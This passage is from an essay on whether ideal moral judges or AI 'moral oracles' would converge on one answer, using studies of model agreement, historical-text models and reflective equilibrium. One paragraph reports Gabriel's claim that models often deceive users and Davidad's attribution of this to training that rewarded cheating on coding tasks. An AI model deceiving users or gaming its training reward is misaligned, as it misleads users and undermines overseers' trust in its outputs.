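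Davidad's explanation is that the most efficient way for a model to become good at planning is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations of whatever they describe. A model that did this for goodness would end up with a better concept of it than the average of human opinion. If Davidad is right, models that learned from different sources should arrive at the same concept through this correction, which would be strong support for uniqueness.

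The evidence for the claim is mostly Davidad's own experience of talking to models. Davidad thinks that question-and-answer tests cannot measure a model's grasp of goodness, but that someone with more than a thousand hours of practice can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Gabriel replies that people who spend so long with models absorb the models' associations and tastes, and so become worse at judging them. This is a serious problem, because an observer influenced by the models will tend to find their moral views convincing whether or not those views are correct.

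Gabriel also argues that if goodness were like integration in calculus, people would have a standard definition of it and agreed methods for solving classes of moral problems. Davidad answers that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. That is a fair reply about human history, but models would still have to show that they can solve moral problems. Gabriel says they give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and often deceive their users. Davidad accepts that they deceive people, but blames training that rewards cheating on coding tasks, and points out that a student can understand calculus and still make mistakes in an exam.

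This defence could excuse almost any error. Davidad does make one prediction that others can check, that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will largely have dissolved by 2032.

People who share a concept of goodness might still reach different verdicts, as Ruth and Tomas do about the drug. In the conversation, Davidad said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Gabriel thought the first claim was too dismissive and doubted that viability made such a difference.

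One commenter offers a different explanation, that models learn the outlooks of many schools of thought and report whichever is dominant. The commenter says that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes gave pro-Russian answers about the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian, and that their answers about drug use were more moralizing in Russian than in other languages. A model that had learned a single concept of goodness should give the same answer in every language. These are one person's observations of old models, but researchers could easily repeat the test on current ones.

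### Common text and similar tuning

Models could also agree because they were trained on overlapping text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains much of the convergence they found. Most of that text comes from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*.

Models give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. For pairs of different models, the average similarity in meaning between responses was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is identical. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river. This agreement is not evidence of what time is really like, because people have made the same comparison for thousands of years and the models learned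 from their writing.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the similarity, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the response pairs they examined that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that score two or three times as often, so shared topics do not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models included a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we don't know whether people would be more original.

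Similarity scores are a poor measure of moral agreement, because two essays on euthanasia might use the same headings and weigh the same considerations but reach opposite conclusions. The river example is more useful as a warning that models from different companies can agree widely even when there is no correct answer.

Tuning is the other likely cause. After a model has learned to predict text, its makers train it to behave like a good assistant, and most companies have similar ideas about what that involves. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no". The untuned version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. All three learned from the same original text, so the chatbot tuning probably caused these preferences.

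A bias toward one answer can look like moral agreement. If two models each answer "no" to 90 per cent of questions, regardless of what is asked, they will give the same answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers who asked each question in only one form might mistake this for shared moral views. If they also asked the reverse of each question, they would find that the models usually answered "no" to both forms.

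Lazar's results on coherence fit this explanation too. Models were more coherent on subjects close to those their tuning covers. Lazar suggests that tuning may give a model a steady character only on familiar subjects, and that on others the model falls back on the mix of views in its original training text. Lazar's group has not yet tested this idea. If it is right, models will be least reliable on new moral questions, which are the ones people would most want an oracle to answer.

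### Models that have read different books

To tell whether models reasoned their way to the same moral conclusions or are imitating the same sources, researchers need capable models trained on different texts and tuned differently. Historians have few societies that developed without contact to compare, but AI researchers can create something similar by choosing the texts each model is trained on.

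Several teams have trained models only on old texts. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used one of these, Talkie, trained on English texts published before 1930. They asked Talkie and a modern model, GPT-5.5, to judge the same morally contested situations as good, bad or neither. They wanted to see whether encountering Talkie would change how 240 people thought about the past. The same design could show where the two models' judgments differ, and whether the differences shrink when both models have the same facts.

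Old texts can give a model different moral starting points. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. When the researchers gave the smaller of two models a phrase from the period, "the Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The prompt invited such a reply, and the model was continuing a newspaper column rather than reflecting on whether the column was right. A useful experiment would test whether a model that started with such a stereotype would reject it after learning the facts and thinking about them.

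Today's historical models are probably too weak for this. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie answered 56 per cent of questions correctly on an easy science test and the paper's own model 43 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a small modern model. If such models disagreed, a defender of uniqueness could say that they were only repeating their training texts. Tuning can also bring modern opinions back in, because it usually relies on modern people or modern AI systems. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this by tuning their model on answers drawn from texts published before 1913.

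A good experiment would vary the training text and the tuning separately. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose knowledge stops at 1840. Suppose researchers built two much stronger models, one from classical Chinese texts and one from old English books. They could tune one copy of each with raters in Shanghai and another with raters in Chicago, then ask all four the administrator's question many times. The table gives invented figures for how often each would choose the younger patient.

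| | Raters in Shanghai | Raters in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese texts | 70% | 40% |
| Old English texts | 65% | 35% |

Here, changing the raters makes a difference of 30 percentage points and changing the texts a difference of only 5, so similar tuning would explain most of any agreement between models. The researchers could then give all four models the same facts and more time to reason. If each chose the younger patient about 90 per cent of the time after that, shared texts or raters could not explain the agreement. If the gaps stayed the same as the models grew more capable, that would be evidence against uniqueness on this question.

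*Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model of past writing may not be a model of past minds. This is a problem for historians, but it would not matter much for testing convergence, which only requires models that start with different values and can reason well about them.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a related plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, which varies how models reason instead of what they read. Some models would give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simple theories. Developers would test the models on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks similar answers from models with very different methods would be evidence that they were tracking the truth.

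That seems right, but all these models would still have learned from human beings, who share a long evolutionary history. The models' agreement might therefore reflect human nature rather than a moral truth that any mind would recognize. A realist should care about this difference, but the administrator may not need to, because Firth's ideal observer is otherwise a normal person, and the ideal-judge standard requires only an answer that every such observer would give.

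Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that models might not converge, however well they reason. Reflection may make a model's beliefs more coherent without correcting the intuitions it started from, and an ideal Kantian may be as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian. In that case, more capable oracles would give the administrator several excellent arguments for each choice.

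## What evidence about real people can show about ideal judges

We can learn about uniqueness from the findings so far only by adding a claim about how ideal judges would differ from the people and AI models that researchers have studied. Both doubters and believers in uniqueness need such a claim, and it is usually the weakest part of their case.

### The argument against uniqueness

The sceptic's argument runs as follows.

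1. Some differences between people's moral judgments remain after training and reflection.
2. Ideal judges differ from trained, reflective people only in having more information, making fewer mistakes and having reflected for longer.
3. If training and reflection have left a difference in place, more information, fewer mistakes and longer reflection would leave it in place too.
4. Therefore, ideal judges would give different answers to some moral questions.

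Good evidence supports the first premise. The order in which cases were presented affected the judgments of even philosophers who called themselves experts on the trolley problem, and ethicists still disagree about normative theory. The second premise follows from the definition of an ideal judge, provided the judge isn't defined as having moral knowledge.

The third premise needs more support. It is false for disagreements caused by missing facts, because more training may not supply those facts. A disagreement that remains after ten years of study might also disappear after a thousand. Similarly, Nora and Felix were still far apart after three studies but almost agreed after ten.

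A sceptic could claim instead that at least some of the remaining differences do not come from ignorance, error or unfinished reflection. That is more plausible, but it is almost the same as the conclusion. To support it, the sceptic has to show that the defusing explanations fail in particular disputes, as Doris and his collaborators tried to do with the culture of honour. According to Fitzpatrick, they claim only that their cases justify "confident speculation" that disagreement would persist, not that they have excluded every such explanation.

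The philosopher Brian Leiter, whom Fitzpatrick cites, thinks disagreement among philosophers is better evidence, because philosophers come closest to ideal conditions. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, replies that philosophers may disagree about reasons for action because they have different evidence. This is a defusing explanation if the evidence consists of facts they could share, but less clearly so if it includes intuitions. An ideal judge would know that Paul feels reluctant to let anyone end a patient's life, but Paul and Marta disagree partly about whether his reluctance is evidence against euthanasia.

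A sceptic could also argue without evidence about real people. *Ideal Disagreement* (2010), a blog post, points out that a disagreement can draw our attention to a coherent rival view that we cannot argue against without assuming our own. Such a view should trouble us equally whether or not anyone has ever held it, though the post recommends not being troubled much. If ideal judges include everyone who could possibly be coherent and well informed, Street's Caligula is enough to refute uniqueness, and surveys are irrelevant. Surveys matter more if an ideal judge must otherwise be a normal person, as Firth thought, because they show how far apart normal people's views are at the start.

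### Errors that an ideal judge would not make

The main objection to the sceptic's argument is that real judges are nothing like ideal ones. A philosopher who accepts diverting the trolley only because she read that case first is responding to something she considers irrelevant. An ideal judge would not make this mistake, so the experiments seem to show only how far from ideal we are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends reflective equilibrium with a related point, that people who seek a wide equilibrium can learn about order and framing effects from psychology and compensate for them.

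We can easily correct for an error when we sometimes know the right answer. If a thermometer reads two degrees in melting ice, which we know is at zero, we can subtract two degrees from its other readings. Changing the order of the cases moved the average rating of the switch case from one side of neutral to the other, so at least one of the two averages must be distorted, but we have no known moral answer to check them against and find out which.

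We might trust people's rating of the switch case more when they see it first, before anything else can influence them. But the rating they give after the push case may be better informed, if the push case reminds them that the man on the sidetrack was also in no danger until someone decided to sacrifice him. A judge free from error would not treat the two cases differently for no reason, but could still accept both actions, condemn both or look for a reason to distinguish them.

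Removing a framing effect does not produce agreement either. Even if we assume, optimistically, that seeing both wordings had eliminated the effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants by the second disaster, they would still have been split roughly 60 to 40 over whether to take the risk.

A defender of uniqueness might define an ideal judge as someone who would have given the same answer whatever the order of the cases. This definition requires more than freedom from error, since Ines made no mistake in either order. It also doesn't explain how anyone could become such a judge. If the outcome of Ines's reflection depends a little on the order however she completes it, then there is no ideal version of Ines whose answer an oracle could report.

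### What goes into the definition

The oracle's designers could avoid these problems by stipulating that an ideal judge has correct moral views. All ideal judges would then agree about every question that has a correct answer. But telling an oracle to answer as such a judge would is just telling it to give the correct answer. The oracle could do this only if it could already determine who should get the drug, and the designers adopted the ideal-judge standard because they did not know how to build an oracle that could determine this.

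Alternatively, they could include only facts, logic and time. The oracle could then look for false beliefs and contradictions without knowing which verdict is right. Whether such judges would agree is then an open empirical question, so the designers cannot assume that the oracle will find a single answer.

The designers of an oracle might try to compromise by including a little moral content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to reflective equilibrium, taken from Kelly and McGrath, that someone could start from the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required. Defenders of the method reply that it should not exclude such judgments in advance, because doing so would require moral criteria that might conflict with the theories people accept after reflection. The designers would probably exclude a person with that judgment anyway, and few people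 would object.

But this exclusion doesn't help with the drug, because neither Ruth nor Tomas favours killing at random. Uncontroversial requirements like this one produce agreement mainly on questions that were never in much doubt. To make the judges agree about the drug, the designers would have to stipulate something about how much a year of life counts, and the oracle's answer would then be the designers' own opinion.

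Fitzpatrick agrees that it would be ad hoc for realists to build a set of inviolable moral beliefs into their method of inquiry so that everyone who used it would agree. He argues that reflective equilibrium is not ad hoc, because many realists had already accepted it for other reasons. That is fair, but if a method has no inviolable beliefs, it is again an open question whether everyone who used it would agree.

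He also notes that realists have trouble deciding how demanding the ideal conditions should be. If they are too demanding, no human could meet them, and if they are too weak, people who meet them will obviously still disagree. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* develops the first worry, arguing that if reflective equilibrium produces agreement only in idealized conditions, it does not explain how real people can come to know moral facts.

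Kawall's comparison with predicting a bat's behaviour is of limited help here. Zoologists have watched bats, but nobody has watched an ideal observer, so an oracle has to extrapolate from people who fall short of that ideal.

### Why agreement among real people has the same gap

Eighty-two per cent of philosophers think abortion in the first trimester is permissible, and support for slavery has collapsed. To draw a conclusion about ideal judges from this agreement, someone who believes in uniqueness has to assume that information and reasoning produced it and that more reflection would not undo it. But shared politics could also produce the majority among philosophers, and further thought can reveal hidden disagreements, as it did when Lena and Omar moved on from hospital cases to the water supply.

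Smith's appeal to history, which *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls the Historical Thesis, has the same difficulty, because the disputes that have ended may differ in kind from those that remain. Suppose a society begins with 100 disputes, of which 60 depend on facts and 40 on values, and that over two centuries argument settles 50 of the factual ones and none of the others. Half of the disputes have ended, but 40 of the remaining 50 depend on values, so the share that argument cannot settle has risen from 40 to 80 per cent.

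Sceptics have to be equally careful about which disputes they count. Philosophers write about trolley cases partly because people find them hard, so disagreement over these cases is weak evidence of how often ideal judges would disagree in general.

Evidence about real people can still change how confident we should be that ideal judges would agree, and Bayes' theorem shows by how much. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that ideal judges would agree about some question, and then learn that trained people disagree about it. Trained people are far from ideal, so the chance that they disagree might be 70 per cent even if ideal judges would agree, and 90 per cent if ideal judges would not. The probability that ideal judges would agree then falls only from 50 to 44 per cent (0.7 ÷ 1.6).

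If we learn instead that trained people agree, the probability that ideal judges would agree rises to 75 per cent under the same assumptions (0.3 ÷ 0.4). But suppose the trained people also share a political outlook, which makes them 50 per cent likely to agree if ideal judges would and 40 per cent likely to agree if ideal judges would not. Their agreement then raises the probability only to 56 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.9). These figures are invented, but the pattern probably holds generally. Disagreement among real people is weak evidence because we should expect a lot of it whether or not ideal judges would agree, while agreement can be stronger evidence if we can rule out other causes.

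### Whether reflective equilibrium brings people together

Philosophers have also asked whether people who followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly would reach the same moral views. Kelly and McGrath argue that they would not if they started from different judgments, though they consider whether starting from justified judgments might be enough to produce agreement. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation, even a shared starting point was not enough to ensure agreement.

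Among their agents, those who usually dealt with a clash by changing how far a case could depart from the principle reached fewer equilibria than those who usually changed the principle itself. But some of the agents who kept tightening their standards ended up accepting no cases. A way of reflecting can therefore lead people to agree without being a good one.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter also describe a model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, whose agents can revise any commitment, unlike the agents in their own model. These agents see all the cases from the start, so the order of cases cannot matter. They adjust their theory to fit their commitments, then their commitments to fit their theory, and repeat this until neither changes. At each stage they balance three aims: the theory should account for the commitments, it should be systematic (a few principles with many consequences), and the commitments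 should stay close to the initial ones.

Being systematic would help Ines choose between her two rules, which both fit the fire and kidney cases. "Save the most years of life" is simpler than "save the most people, and break ties by years of life", which combines two principles. If she prefers the simpler rule, she will treat the younger patient whichever case she considered first.

Now suppose Ines is also sure about a third case. A ferry is sinking, and she can rescue either a child with seventy years ahead or three pensioners with fifteen years each. She would rescue the pensioners. The longer rule fits this verdict, but the simpler one does not, because the child has seventy years to the pensioners' forty-five. Ines has to decide how much fit matters compared with simplicity. As a rough version of the model, score each rule by

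score = w × fit + (1 − w) × simplicity,

where fit is the share of her three verdicts that the rule matches, and simplicity is 1 for one principle and ½ for two.

| Rule | Fit | Simplicity | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.7 | Who gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people, then most years | 1 | ½ | 0.75 | 0.85 | the two older patients |
| Most years | ⅔ | 1 | 0.83 | 0.77 | the younger patient |

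The rules tie when w is 0.6. If w is lower, Ines should abandon her verdict about the ferry and treat the younger patient. If w is higher, she should keep the verdict and treat the older two. She can know every fact about the ferry and the hospital, and reason perfectly, and still not know what w should be.

Even so, a preference for systematic theories could exclude many views. Judges who value simplicity are unlikely to settle on the rule that a patient with y years left counts for y to the power 0.45. They are more likely to ignore years altogether or to count every year equally, the two views Ruth and Tomas hold about the drug. The philosopher Michael DePaul similarly thinks that wide reflective equilibrium would lead people to a small number of significantly different moral views rather than one.

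Scanlon recommends that two people who reach different equilibria trace their reasoning back to where they diverged and ask which of them made the better decision there. This would expose some mistakes, but it may also just lead them back to w. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would agree more quickly and reliably, especially if some were more influential than others. But this is hard to count in favour of uniqueness, because an influential agent could draw the others towards a bad view as easily as a good one.

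Singer objects more generally that the wide version of the method is "close to vacuous" because any criticism of the method can be treated as part of it. Scanlon accepts part of this. He describes the method as a level playing field, on which principles and judgments of every kind are candidates for acceptance. Treating them equally may be right at the start, but it does not tell us how much weight to give each when they conflict.

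### What an oracle could do if the judges disagree

Suppose an oracle has worked out that ideal judges would disagree about the administrator's question. The administrator still has to give the drug to somebody. As before, each judge values saving a patient with y years left at yᵃ, where the exponent a runs from 0 (Ruth) to 1 (Tomas).

A cautious oracle would answer only where all admissible judges agree. It would decline to say whether the hospital should treat one patient aged twenty or two aged seventy, but it could answer some similar questions. The table shows what the judges would choose if the number of older patients were different.

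| Older patients | Who would treat them instead of the younger patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | nobody (Ruth is indifferent) |
| 2 | judges with a below 0.50 |
| 3 | judges with a below 0.79 |
| 4 | everyone except Tomas, who is indifferent |
| 5 | everyone |

This resembles Rawls's later idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines support the same political principles for different reasons. But the oracle gives no answer in the cases where the administrator most needs help. The lack of an answer also has consequences, since the hospital will probably then follow its usual rule, such as treating whoever arrived first. The oracle can answer fewer questions as the designers admit more kinds of judge, and if they admit Street's Caligula, it may not be able to answer that torture is wrong.

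The oracle could instead report how ideal judges would split, for example that 60 per cent would treat the older patients and 40 per cent the younger. But there is no population of ideal judges to count, so the oracle would have to choose some real people, work out what each would think if idealized, and count their answers. It might find 60 per cent in favour of treating the older patients if it started from the hospital's patients, but 45 per cent if it started from bioethicists. If an administrator treated the figure as a vote, the decision could depend on which people the oracle had chosen.

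A better report would replace the percentages with the judgment that the answer depends on: "If you think a patient with sixty years ahead counts for more than twice as much as one with fifteen, treat the younger patient. Otherwise, treat the older two." (At exactly twice as much, the two choices are equally good.) This is accurate and might well help the administrator think, but she would still have to answer the moral question herself.

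The oracle could go further by working out the administrator's own values. It might ask whether she would save one patient with sixty years ahead or two with twenty years each. If she would save the one, her a must be above 0.63, because 3ᵃ must be greater than 2, and the oracle can tell her to treat the younger patient. But if the daughter of one of the older patients asks the same oracle and her a is below 0.63, it will tell her that the hospital should treat her parent. Both answers are correct relative to the person who asked, and the hospital, which has only one supply of the drug, cannot follow both. An oracle of this kind would also give a cruel person cruel advice. And the administrator may have asked because she was unsure whether her values were right, in which case she did not want a report of what they imply.

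Finally, people could choose a procedure and agree to follow its results. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith allows for this because he thinks people can choose which idealizing process to treat as authoritative, even though none is privileged. For example, the hospital's trustees might have the oracle collect the public's judgments about particular cases and look for the rule that scores best when w is 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar proposals, in which philosophers test their principles against the public's judgments because their theories may already have shaped their own.

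Such a procedure gives the same answer to everyone who asks, and patients can find out in advance how the hospital will decide. Courts gain something similar by following precedent. But if the public's judgments matched Ines's, the oracle would choose the two older patients with w at 0.7 and the younger one with w at 0.5. The trustees would have decided who got the drug when they chose w, perhaps without realizing it. If every hospital used the same oracle, one choice of w would decide the matter for all of them. An administrator who was told only that an ideal judge would give this answer would have no reason to question it.
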